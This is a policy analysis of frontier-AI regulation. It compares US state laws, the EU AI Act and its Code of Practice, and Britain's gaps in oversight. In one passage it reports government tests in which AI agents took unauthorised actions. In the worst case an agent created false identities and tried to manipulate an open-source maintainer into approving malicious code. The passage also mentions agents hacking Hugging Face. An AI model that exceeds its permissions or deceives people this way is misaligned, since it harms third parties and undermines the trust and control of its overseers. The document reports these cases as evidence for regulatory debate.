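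New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Earlier versions would have required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and stopped developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed all three provisions.

Illinois approved a stricter law, SB 315, in 2026. It requires developers to have outside evaluators examine their work. The evaluators must report any violations they find and can face penalties if they don't do their job.

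### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared these three laws with SB 1047, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice. It also included two voluntary texts: the commitments that AI companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and Anthropic's proposal for a transparency law.

All nine frameworks require or ask developers to do four things:

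- write a safety framework and keep it up to date
- publish it, if necessary with sensitive parts removed
- assess whether a model has dangerous capabilities
- take measures to reduce the risks they find

Only three of the nine texts were statutes or bills that a state had approved by June 2026, when the analysis ends. CSIS also chose texts about the safety of frontier models, so their shared safety measures are unsurprising. The comparison shows that lawmakers who regulate frontier developers tend to choose the same tools, but not that most lawmakers want to regulate them.

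The frameworks differ much more over which models they cover. The California and New York thresholds are 10²⁶ operations, while the EU's is 10²⁵, and the two states' main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. A start-up with revenue of $200 million that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would have the full set of EU duties if it sold the model in Paris. It would not have most of California's duties, even if it were based in San Francisco.

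CSIS used estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI to count three models above 10²⁶ in May 2026 and about 15 between the two thresholds. It concluded that California's law would in practice cover only OpenAI and xAI. Two companies is probably too low, because developers rarely publish how much computation they used, and Anthropic has written a compliance framework for the California law.

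California has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate smaller models. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's attorney general propose extending the law to smaller developers, though only the legislature could have made that change. The final text omitted this provision.

| | Main risks covered | Harm that the text treats as catastrophic, or as a serious incident in the EU | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside evaluation |
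|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control, and risks to society such as large-scale manipulation | A single death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Required, unless the model is similar to one already found safe or no qualified evaluator is available |
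| California SB 53 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and other serious crimes with little human control, loss of control | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Optional, with disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Optional, with disclosure |
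| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in California | Required |

The gap between one death and 50 is a little misleading, because the American figure determines which risks a developer has to plan for, while the European list determines which incidents it has to report. California has a separate reporting list, which includes cases where loss of control over a model injures one person. The rules differ more in the kinds of harm they cover. A model that manipulated millions of voters without injuring anyone could fall under the EU's rules but would probably not count as a catastrophe in any of the three states.

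### Where the state laws came from

California's SB 53 has neither the EU's threshold nor its concern with manipulation, which suggests that California did not copy the EU. SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ comes from Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued while the EU was still negotiating its rules for general-purpose models. According to CSIS, the EU negotiators used the order as a benchmark, so some of the influence ran from the US to the EU.

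The CSIS paper therefore concludes that a Brussels effect does not explain the common elements. One of its two authors now advises a political group in the European Parliament and has no obvious reason to play down the EU's influence.

Another possible explanation is that the same people worked on several texts at once. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported California's SB 1047 and began chairing a working group on the EU's Code of Practice soon after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after the veto. The same few developers and many of the same campaign groups lobbied in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels, but hardly anyone from poorer countries took part.

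This explains why the texts are similar, but it makes the EU's own contribution impossible to isolate. Bengio may have taken ideas from California to Brussels, or from Brussels to California.

Industry practice is a more likely source for the central requirement. The first company frameworks came before any of these laws, and Anthropic wrote its 2025 proposal specifically for legislators. The provisions that states removed also suggest that companies had a lot of influence. California added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. New York also removed it after fierce opposition, but Illinois kept it.

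The clearest copying is between US states. New York's bill originally covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, with a separate rule for cheaper models trained on the output of larger ones. The final version dropped both and adopted California's revenue threshold, which the Massachusetts bill also uses. New York, Illinois and Massachusetts also copied California's figure of 50 deaths. CSIS suggests that SB 53, once enacted, established a version that other states could pass without repeating the fight over SB 1047.

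### The federal attempt to override the states

Congress can pass a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject, which American lawyers call pre-emption. The Trump administration wants Congress to do this for AI, arguing that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies down.

In 2025 Republicans tried to include a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

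The most detailed proposal so far is the Great American AI Act, a draft released on 4 June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would stop states from regulating AI development for three years, but would write many of the same duties for frontier developers into federal law. It was still a discussion draft when CSIS finished its analysis that month. The state laws stay in force unless Congress passes such a law or a court strikes them down.

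Federal pre-emption of state AI laws could weaken or strengthen the EU's influence. If Congress adopted the Obernolte and Trahan draft, American developers would have federal duties similar to California's, and other countries could copy an American law instead of the EU's. If Congress instead overrode state laws without replacing them, the EU Act would become the main binding law on the safety of American frontier models. Companies could then weaken any practice that only state laws had required, in the United States and probably elsewhere.

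### Disagreement over the Act as a model

Drawing on the work of Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, Crum sees what is happening as experimentalist governance rather than the work of a global standard-setter. Governments face a common problem and nobody knows which rules work, so each tries its own approach, watches the others and borrows what seems useful. The EU learns from other governments too. The Act itself contains two experiments, since national authorities supervise most high-risk uses while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models centrally, and either approach might turn out to work better.

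South Korea's law fits this description well, with its European categories, American threshold and very low fines. Crum also thought other countries might copy the Act's bans, because they are its most concrete part. Brazil's bill copied them, but South Korea's law did not.

The theory is less convincing about why governments choose the rules they do. Experimentalism assumes that governments compare results, and in 2024 there were no results to compare. Brazilian senators dropped the protections for workers because industry asked them to, not because such rules had failed in Europe. Crum's theory is consistent with every country having a different law, but one would expect the same outcome if governments learned nothing from each other.

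Almada and Radu worry that if other countries copy the AI Act, the EU will spread the law's text at the expense of the values it wanted to promote. The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it wrote the Act as a product safety law under its power to regulate the single market. Product safety law treats risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. That works for a faulty boiler, but much less well for a hiring system that slightly disadvantages thousands of people, none of whom can point to a serious injury. A country that copied the Act would get this weakness too, even though its own constitution might allow something better.

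They thought this was less likely to happen through legislation than through companies' own practices, because most countries are free to add their own rights. Brazil's bill supports that reasoning, since it adds rights and liability rules to the European structure. South Korea is closer to what they feared, because it only asks companies to make efforts to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and it accepts an EU assessment.

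Almada and Radu were also concerned about a convention on AI being negotiated by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries. The convention started from human rights rather than product safety. The EU's governments instructed the Commission to keep it compatible with the Act, and Almada and Radu argued that this was weakening an agreement that could have made up for the Act's gaps. The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and leaves countries considerable freedom in how they apply it, especially to private companies.

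The Elcano Royal Institute argues that other governments will copy the Act only if it deals properly with the worst risks. It checked the Act against nine malicious uses of AI and found extensive coverage of only one, state surveillance. It found partial coverage of four others, including fraud and cyber attacks. It found almost no coverage of the remaining four, which were biological and chemical weapons, AI deliberately released to cause harm, autonomous weapons, and the use of AI to concentrate power.

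Many of these gaps are deliberate, because other EU or national laws already cover fraud, hacking and online content. A country that copied only the Act would get the gaps without the laws that cover them.

Elcano's count is too harsh where frontier AI is concerned. The Act's articles on systemic risk don't mention biological weapons, but the Code of Practice requires signatories to assess that danger. A country that wanted the same protection would need to copy the Code as well as the Act. Since Elcano wrote, the Omnibus has also closed one gap by banning systems that generate abusive sexual images.

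There is also little sign that legislatures choose a model by how much it covers, as Elcano assumes. South Korea left out the Act's bans, and Brazil's senators narrowed their bill. If these governments had turned away from the EU's law because it covered too little, they would have added more than they removed. Elcano's argument is better as advice on what a good copy would need than as an explanation of what governments have done.

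### What the EU's postponements do to its standing

*The EU's AI Power Play* (Csernatoni, 2025) warned in May 2025 that the EU was risking its credibility as a rule-maker by turning towards deregulation. By then the Commission had shelved its planned AI liability law. Elcano made the same complaint about the Omnibus, which has since postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027. Elcano also said that other governments would have to wait longer to see whether the Act works.

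Because of the delay, some countries that followed the EU will have rules in force before it does. South Korea's rules on AI in hiring and lending have applied since January 2026, almost two years before the EU's take effect in December 2027. Vietnam's transition periods also end before then. Brazilian legislators who want to know how such rules affect employers will therefore find more evidence in South Korea than in the EU, although South Korea's suspension of fines limits what that evidence can show.

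It is harder to show that the postponement has changed any country's policy. Canada's bill lapsed ten months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and Brazil's Senate weakened its bill a year before the proposal. The Brazilian vote was delayed in the same month that EU institutions agreed on the postponement, but Brazil was also preparing for a presidential election.

The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models in place, so the EU's standing on frontier AI is a separate matter. Other legislatures will probably learn more from the inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic than from the Omnibus about whether those duties are worth copying. If the Court of Justice decided that the Act doesn't cover accidents during internal testing, California's text would be a better starting point for a country that wanted to cover models before their release.

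## What EU rules do for a country without its own law

A country that adopts none of the EU's rules can still benefit from the AI Act, because its people mostly use the same models as Europeans. Britain is a useful case for judging how much, since it has no frontier AI law, its people face much the same dangers as people in the EU, and a parliamentary committee recently listed what Britain's framework lacks.

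### The case for relying on the EU

Because developers sell much the same model everywhere, the training, testing and security work they do for the EU also protects people in Britain. If EU law leads a developer to train its model to refuse questions about nerve agents, the model also refuses users in Britain, and Britain pays nothing for it. The EU also has more bargaining power because it has about 450 million people, compared with Britain's 69 million.

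A British law would have drawbacks. Developers would have to satisfy a second set of officials, and the government would need more people who can test frontier models, and these people are scarce and expensive. Some companies might also release models later in Britain, which has so far had fewer delays than the EU.

The benefit of a British law depends partly on what the EU's rules already achieve. Suppose that the checks companies do for the EU catch a share p of a model's dangerous faults, and that a British check would catch a share q of the faults they miss. If developers repair whatever anyone finds, the British check increases the share of faults caught by

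(1 − p) × q

If p is 80% and q is 70%, Britain's check catches another 14 faults in every 100. But if British testers mostly repeat what the developer has already done for Brussels, q might be only 10%, and the gain falls to two faults in 100. These numbers are invented for illustration. Relying on the EU makes sense if its checks are good and Britain's would be similar, because a second law would then add little. A second law adds much more if the EU's checks are poor or if British officials would look for different dangers.

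The formula covers only faults in the model. A law can also require that officials be told about an incident, let them stop a release, or help someone injured by a product.

### The committee's ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee focused mostly on voluntary cooperation, Britain's current approach. Its inquiry began on 13 October 2026 with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, who explained the safety concerns that had led them to leave. The committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) describes how MPs then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and heard from AISI and senior officials. The committee published its first report five weeks later.

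The committee praised AISI's work but pointed out how much it depends on companies' goodwill. Developers do not have to show AISI a new model before they release it, tell the government about incidents, or act when officials judge a model's risks differently. If AISI thought a model was too dangerous to release and its developer disagreed, the developer would decide. The committee argued that decisions about which risks society accepts should ultimately rest with the government, which is accountable to Parliament.

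The table shows how far the Act and the Code of Practice fill each of the committee's ten gaps. "Partly" means that EU law gives people in Britain some of the missing protection, usually because they use the same model as people in the EU.

| Gap in the UK framework | Does EU law fill it for people in the UK? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Partly | Companies that sign the Code must define risk tiers, and they can use the same tiers in every market. But the companies choose them, and Parliament has no say. |
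| 2. Statutory powers for model access | Not at all | The Commission can demand a model for testing. British officials have to ask. |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | Partly | The Code requires outside evaluation, with exceptions, and any resulting improvements reach Britain. The AI Office gets the model report, and London has no right to it. |
| 4. Controls on internal use, training and containment | Partly | Developers must secure their models, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers internal testing. It may miss models that companies never sell. |
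| 5. Safety evidence before release | Partly | Signatories must assess a model before releasing it in the EU. They could release it in Britain earlier, and British officials have no right to the evidence. |
| 6. Mandatory incident reporting | Not at all | Developers must report serious incidents to authorities in the EU. Nobody has to tell London. |
| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | Not at all | The Commission can restrict a model only in the EU. |
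| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | Partly | A developer that publishes a model with systemic risk in the EU must assess it first, and everyone downloads the same file. But the developer can exclude the EU, and nobody can recall the copies. |
| 9. Liability and redress | Not at all | The Act gives victims in Britain no right to compensation, so they normally have to rely on British law. |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | Partly | EU law protects workers in the EU. The Act also gives staff in Britain more breaches that they can report under British law. |

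EU law fills none of the gaps completely. It helps most where a developer has to work on the model itself, such as by testing it or adding a safeguard. It does nothing for the four gaps where British officials lack a power or a warning, or British victims lack a remedy. If a developer fixes a model after an EU inspection, the fix may also reach Britain, but British officials still gain no power to inspect the next model.

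Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers who report a breach of a legal obligation, even one under another country's law. A researcher at Google DeepMind in London who learned that the company had misled the AI Office could therefore have some protection at home. But British law sets stricter conditions for reporting to most outside bodies than for telling an employer. A researcher who reported a lawful release because they thought it was reckless could also find it harder to qualify for protection.

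### What stays in Brussels

Suppose a developer tests a model for the EU and finds that it gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. The developer retrains the model until it refuses, and everyone, including users in Britain, gets the safer version. But the report on the problem goes to the AI Office, and British officials have no right to see it. The report might explain which step the model had made easier and how confident the testers were that the fix would last. British officials would want to know this before deciding, for example, how strictly to control sales of synthetic DNA.

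If the AI Office thought the repair was inadequate, it could order the developer to withdraw the model from the EU. The developer might withdraw it everywhere, since selling a model in Britain after the AI Office had found it unsafe would invite lawsuits and bad publicity. But it could instead keep selling the model in Britain while it challenged the order in court, and British ministers could only ask it to stop.

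After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the EU's AI Office could send OpenAI a formal request for information. British officials could have asked the same questions, but they could not have forced the company to answer. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, was still asking the AI minister what reporting requirements applied to such incidents. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

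Incident reports are most useful when they arrive quickly. On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks that month than in the previous six months combined, according to a transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Some of the increase may reflect greater willingness to report, but either way Britain was learning about attacks from public bodies and companies in the country that had noticed them. A developer might see misuse of its model earlier, when there was still time to warn other targets.

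Public documents are only a partial substitute. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Redactions can be justified, since a detailed account of a safeguard may help someone defeat it. The AI Office could demand the missing passages if it needed them to check compliance with the Act, but a British official would have to rely on Anthropic's goodwill.

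The EU's remedies for victims also apply only within the EU. New EU product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. Someone in Lyon who is injured by a defective AI product may be able to claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Someone with the same injury in Liverpool would normally have to rely on Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987. Parliament wrote that law with physical goods in mind, and it may not cover software supplied online.

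### Depending on another legislature

Britain has had no vote on EU law since it left in 2020, so British ministers and voters had no part in the decision when EU institutions agreed to postpone the high-risk rules until December 2027. The EU has so far kept its duties for general-purpose models, but it could weaken them, and the Commission can change the computing threshold without a new statute. If the duties were weakened, p in the formula above would fall. If p fell from 80% to 40%, a British check that caught 70% of the remaining faults would catch 42 faults in every 100 instead of 14. But setting up a capable regulator would take time, so Britain might go without protection for years.

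Norway is in a similar position. It is outside the EU and has no vote on the rules of the single market, but it adopts most of them. However, it writes these rules into Norwegian law, so its own authorities can enforce many of them. Britain would get less from relying on the Act than Norway gets from adopting EU law, although Britain would also be free to ignore rules it disliked.

The EU's priorities may also differ from Britain's. This probably matters little for the worst dangers, such as biological weapons, but it matters more for risks that depend on a country's institutions or languages. The AI Office has no particular reason to check whether a model's refusals work as well in Welsh as in French, or whether an agent could disrupt a computer system that only the National Health Service uses. A British tester would be more likely to check both, which means a higher q in the formula.

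In a July transcript in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, gave MPs two tests of whether a country is sovereign in AI. It must have access to critical inputs such as chips, and it must be able to shape the technology according to its own values. Relying on the EU might be compatible with the first test, but it does badly on the second. Britain would get safeguards that reflect European values, which are often close to its own, but it would have little influence if those values diverged.

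If a developer now released a frontier model in Britain but not in the EU, as Meta planned to do with a version of Llama in 2024, the AI Act's duties would not apply, and British users would get none of the safeguards the EU might have required. Companies that find the duties most burdensome are the most likely to stay out of the EU, so the models outside the Act could be riskier than average. The problem is small for now because the leading American developers sell their main models in both markets. It is more serious for models that developers use only internally and for open-weight models whose licences exclude the EU.

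### What the committee recommended

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought that Britain might need five approaches at once, because each has limits when a government uses it alone:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
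- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

It also asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together, and said regulation would have to become more flexible to keep up with the technology.

Several of these proposals go beyond what Britain could get from the EU. The digital rights framework would give people in Britain remedies of their own. Criminal penalties would apply to individuals, while the AI Act, as the Elcano Royal Institute noted, does not cover people's personal, non-professional use of AI systems. The Act expects providers to limit misuse and leaves the rest to criminal law.

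Depending on its wording, a duty to prevent harm could be stricter than the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If developers had to prevent every harm, they could hardly release a general-purpose model, so Parliament would have to say which harms counted and how much effort was enough. This is the first gap on the committee's list, and a new duty would not automatically fill it.

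The committee justified its recommendations partly on economic grounds. It cited OECD estimates that AI could raise Britain's annual labour productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to up to £38 billion in extra output a year. It argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It also saw a chance for Britain to export AI assurance services, which test AI systems and check companies' claims about them. A legal requirement for independent checks would give these businesses customers at home.

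The £38 billion is an estimate of what AI could add, not of how much of that gain depends on regulation. Defenders of relying on EU rules might argue that a hospital in Leeds could trust a model because it meets EU requirements, but the hospital would need to know that those requirements covered the model and that somebody was enforcing them. If something went wrong, it would also have to find help outside the Act.

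The objection about duplicate costs is much weaker for some gaps than for others. A second programme of safety tests could be expensive, but a developer that has already written a model report for the AI Office could send London a copy for almost nothing, and could do the same with incident notices. Britain could therefore fill part of the fifth and sixth gaps by requiring copies of these documents. Developers might object that wider circulation makes leaks more likely. That is a reasonable concern about detailed reports on dangerous capabilities, but a much weaker reason to withhold an urgent warning.

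A convention would give Britain a formal part in writing the rules, which EU law cannot do. The committee has invited evidence on how to secure a convention during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Burnham set out four principles, which include having developers report incidents rapidly and independent experts carry out checks, possibly from inside the companies. Byrne told him that they echoed much of the committee's report. The principles are not binding, and Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation with other governments.

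### How defenders of reliance reply

Defenders of reliance can reply that the EU could share its information with other countries. In August 2025, Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* urged the AI Office to help regulators elsewhere learn from the Code, and to share findings with the international network of AI safety institutes, to which AISI belongs. But it was referring mainly to lessons from drafting the Code, such as how to run a consultation and deal with lobbying. Those lessons would help a country write its own law, but not find out what a particular model could do.

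Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if the two sides have agreed on adequate protection for it. Britain could try to negotiate such an agreement. But AISI is not a regulator, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee stressed, so the Commission might not be able to send it confidential reports under this provision. Britain could name an existing regulator to receive them or create a new one. Even then, the Commission would not have to share them.

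Companies can also give Britain information directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credited AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, although it had no legal power to demand the models. This is good evidence that a country can learn a lot without a statute, but weaker evidence for relying on the EU, since the information came from AISI's own relationships with developers. Decisions in other countries can also disrupt this access. At the July hearing of the Business and Trade Committee, Byrne said the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models.

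The other reply is that existing laws still apply in a country without an AI law. In Britain, someone who uses a chatbot to write scam messages commits fraud, and someone who uses an agent to break into a hospital's computers commits an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Britain also has its own laws on online platforms and digital markets, two areas where other EU laws support the AI Act. A country with weaker laws would have less protection against harm from the same models.

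But criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done, and it punishes the person who misused the model. The Elcano Royal Institute considered the threat of prosecution a weak deterrent, because AI makes malicious acts easier and more tempting. Prosecution also does little against a hacker abroad whom British police cannot arrest.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) examined how well existing British law protects people, drawing on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. It found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and nobody to coordinate them. As a result, some people would be harmed and get no redress. It also found that large developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. For example, a small recruitment agency could have to pay for discrimination by a model it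 could not inspect.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Its chair, Alex Sobel, did not regard EU law as a ready-made answer, saying in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's current approach to AI was fit for purpose.

Much of this committee's evidence concerned particular uses of AI, such as profiling prisoners, flagging workers for disciplinary action and recognising faces in public. Britain can expect EU rules to help least with these uses. If a British police force buys a face-recognition system from a company that sells only in Britain, the people scanned have to rely entirely on British law.

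## Regulation through principles and existing regulators

Most of the law that protects people in Britain from a faulty or misused AI system is older than the technology. In its white paper of March 2023, the British government chose to keep relying on that law. It feared that a new AI statute would soon be out of date and would burden small companies, so it asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

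- **Safety, security and robustness.** A system should work reliably, and the people responsible for it should keep checking for risks.
- **Transparency and explainability.** People should be able to find out when an organisation uses AI and, where it matters, how the system reached its result.
- **Fairness.** A system should not undermine people's legal rights or discriminate unlawfully.
- **Accountability and governance.** An identifiable person or company should answer for what the system does.
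- **Contestability and redress.** People should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

These principles are not legally binding on their own. The government left them out of statute and said it might later legally require regulators to have regard to them, but Parliament has not passed such a requirement. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models. But the King's Speech of May 2026, which listed the government's planned bills, contained no standalone AI bill, as IT Brief UK noted.

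Regulators can therefore enforce a principle only where it matches a power they already have. In April 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how banks and insurers treat their customers, matched each of the five principles to its existing rules. It linked fairness to the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to work towards good outcomes for their customers, and accountability to the rules that make named senior managers answerable for parts of a bank. The FCA can fine a bank that breaks such rules, whether the mistake came from an employee or a program.

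The medicines regulator can do much the same for software that diagnoses disease, because the law on medical devices already covers it. No regulator has comparable powers over a general-purpose model itself.

### What AISI does by agreement

AISI studies those models, but it is not a regulator. A developer gives it access to a model, often before release, and its staff try to get around the model's safeguards or make it do dangerous things. They then tell the developer what they found. AISI has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan, and in October 2026 they were testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

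Tests from July 2026 give an idea of how much a government can learn this way. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that AISI ran AI agents 122 times over four days and recorded 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs. Seventeen involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade one maintainer to approve the code.

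AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Ordinary customers would probably see such behaviour much less often. Only a tester with the developer's cooperation can switch off those safeguards, so the results depended on cooperation that either company could have withdrawn.

### A refused loan

The British approach works best when a British organisation has made a decision about a particular person. For example, a bank might refuse a woman in Leeds a £15,000 loan because its AI model misread her irregular income as a sign of financial trouble.

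She can start with data protection law, which Parliament amended in 2025. If the bank made the decision without meaningful human involvement, it must give her information about the decision and let her put her side, ask for a person to intervene, and contest the result. She can also complain to the bank, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If the reply does not satisfy her, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can order the bank to reconsider her application and compensate her, and its decision binds the bank if she accepts it.

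The FCA can look beyond her case to the bank's records, which might show that the model wrongly rejects thousands of self-employed people. The FCA could then make the bank correct the model and compensate the others. If the model put women or an ethnic minority at a disadvantage without good reason, the applicant might also have a claim under the Equality Act 2010, though she would need evidence about other applicants that only the bank holds.

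These remedies are fairly good, but she can use them only if she suspects that something went wrong. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that organisations are not open enough about how they use AI in decisions, and that people lack effective ways to challenge the results. It also warned that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. If a bank employee spent ten seconds approving each refusal, the bank might argue that a person had made the decision and that the safeguards for automated decisions did not apply.

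The applicant also has remedies only against the bank. If the fault was in a general-purpose model from an American developer, the FCA could make the bank stop using the model but would normally have no power to make the developer fix it. The bank could try to recover its losses under its contract with the developer, but the contract may limit the developer's liability. A landlord or employer might be using the same faulty model, and the FCA does not supervise either of them.

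### A dangerous capability in an American model

A dangerous capability is harder to deal with, because there may be no British company whose conduct a regulator can correct. For example, AISI might test an American model before release and find that it can break into water companies' control systems.

AISI would tell the developer, which would most likely add safeguards or delay the release, since few companies want to be responsible for an attack on a water supply. But the developer would make the final decision, because British regulators cannot block a release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights pointed out.

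Ministers could still ask a developer to delay a release. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." No British law required them to follow this appeal.

The government's other options are all ways to protect potential victims. The drinking water regulator could tell water companies to strengthen their systems, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) could publish a warning. The government could also search its own software for weaknesses. Narayan said two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 18 government departments. This work is valuable whatever a developer does, particularly against open-weight models, which nobody can recall. But if a developer could fix a problem and doesn't, thousands of organisations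 may have to protect themselves against it.

Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, defended the emphasis on expertise with an example from 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in factories, but they achieved little until it created an inspectorate, initially of four inspectors. The example supports having an AISI, but it is a weak argument for leaving it without powers, because the Factory Act of 1833 gave the inspectors a right to enter the mills, whereas AISI's specialists need the developer's permission.

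### Knowledge of each field

The main argument for relying on existing regulators is that harm depends on how people use a model. An error rate of 2% hardly matters when a model recommends films, but it could kill people if the model calculates doses of insulin. The medicines regulator knows what a wrong dose does, and the FCA knows how lenders treat people in debt. A new AI regulator would have to hire people with that expertise or consult the regulators that already have it.

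The Joint Committee on Human Rights objected that British law applies mainly when somebody puts an AI system to use, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. A hospital can check whether a tool suits its patients, but it cannot see how the developer trained the underlying model. The committee did not dispute the value of rules that fit the use, but it wanted graded duties along the whole supply chain, so that each company would have to prevent the harms it could.

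Sector regulators' expertise also helps less with risks that aren't specific to any sector. A model that explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous whether its user works in a bank or a hospital, and no sector regulator is responsible for the model as a whole.

A single product can also fall under several regulators. An AI tool for hiring can be subject to data protection, discrimination and employment law, which different bodies enforce. Britain has a forum where the regulators for data protection, finance, competition and communications coordinate their work, but it has no other members and cannot give those four orders. The committee proposed a statutory oversight body to be the central contact for concerns about AI, with powers to set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. This would give the applicant in Leeds one place to go, although the new body and the FCA would still have to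 agree on which of them dealt with her bank.

### Speed and its limits

Regulators can revise guidance in weeks, while passing a statute often takes years. The EU AI Act came into force more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

The NCSC published guidance on AI agents in August 2026, soon after that summer's incidents. According to DIGIT, it expected good practice to change as the evidence developed. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* listed the recommendations, which organisations could act on immediately. They included restricting what agents can access, recording what they do and keeping a way to shut them down quickly.

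But the advice was for organisations that use agents, and it could not make a developer change its model. A government can also withdraw guidance as easily as it issues it, and a regulator that lacks a power can get it only through legislation.

In January 2026, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of women without their consent. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X, the social network where many of the images appeared, and X restricted the feature within days. This was a success for sector regulation, because Ofcom had applied an existing law, the Online Safety Act, to an American company. But Ofcom said it could not investigate the separate Grok app in the same way, because the Act did not cover every kind of chatbot.

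The government then announced that it would amend another bill to bring such chatbots under the Act. In Pinsent Masons' *‘Tailored rules’ for AI chatbots ‘would add to Online Safety Act complexity’*, the lawyer Lauro Fava warned that chatbots would probably need their own rules in a law that was already too prescriptive. Repeated amendments like this could make Britain's AI law as complicated as a single statute would be, and harder to find.

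### Who bears the cost

Relying on existing regulators costs the government little because it needs no large new agency. In February 2024 the government offered regulators only £10 million in total to build up their expertise in AI. The approach also means that a small company making a low-risk product does not have to fill in forms for an AI regulator.

The whole system can still be expensive when its public budget is low. The table of contents of the Joint Committee on Human Rights report lists regulators' resources and technical expertise among the problems with existing protections. Regulators that cannot afford specialists have to rely more on what companies tell them.

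The approach can also move costs from developers to their customers. Suppose 200 lenders use the same model and each spends £50,000 checking it for the same basic faults, for a total of £10 million. If the developer could do those checks once for £1 million and share the results, the other £9 million would be wasted. Each lender would still have to test how the model treated its own applicants, so a duty on the developer would replace only part of the lenders' testing. The saving would also be small for a model that only two or three lenders used.

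### How far companies have kept their promises

Britain relies on voluntary cooperation for most of what its regulators cannot require, so its approach depends heavily on whether developers keep their commitments. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul co-hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. They also promised to publish safety frameworks explaining this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

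Most of the 20 signatories eventually published something, but METR counted only 12 companies with frameworks, so at least eight signatories had none that it recognised. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, also counted 12 companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025. Some signatories were late. xAI, for example, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and completed it in August.

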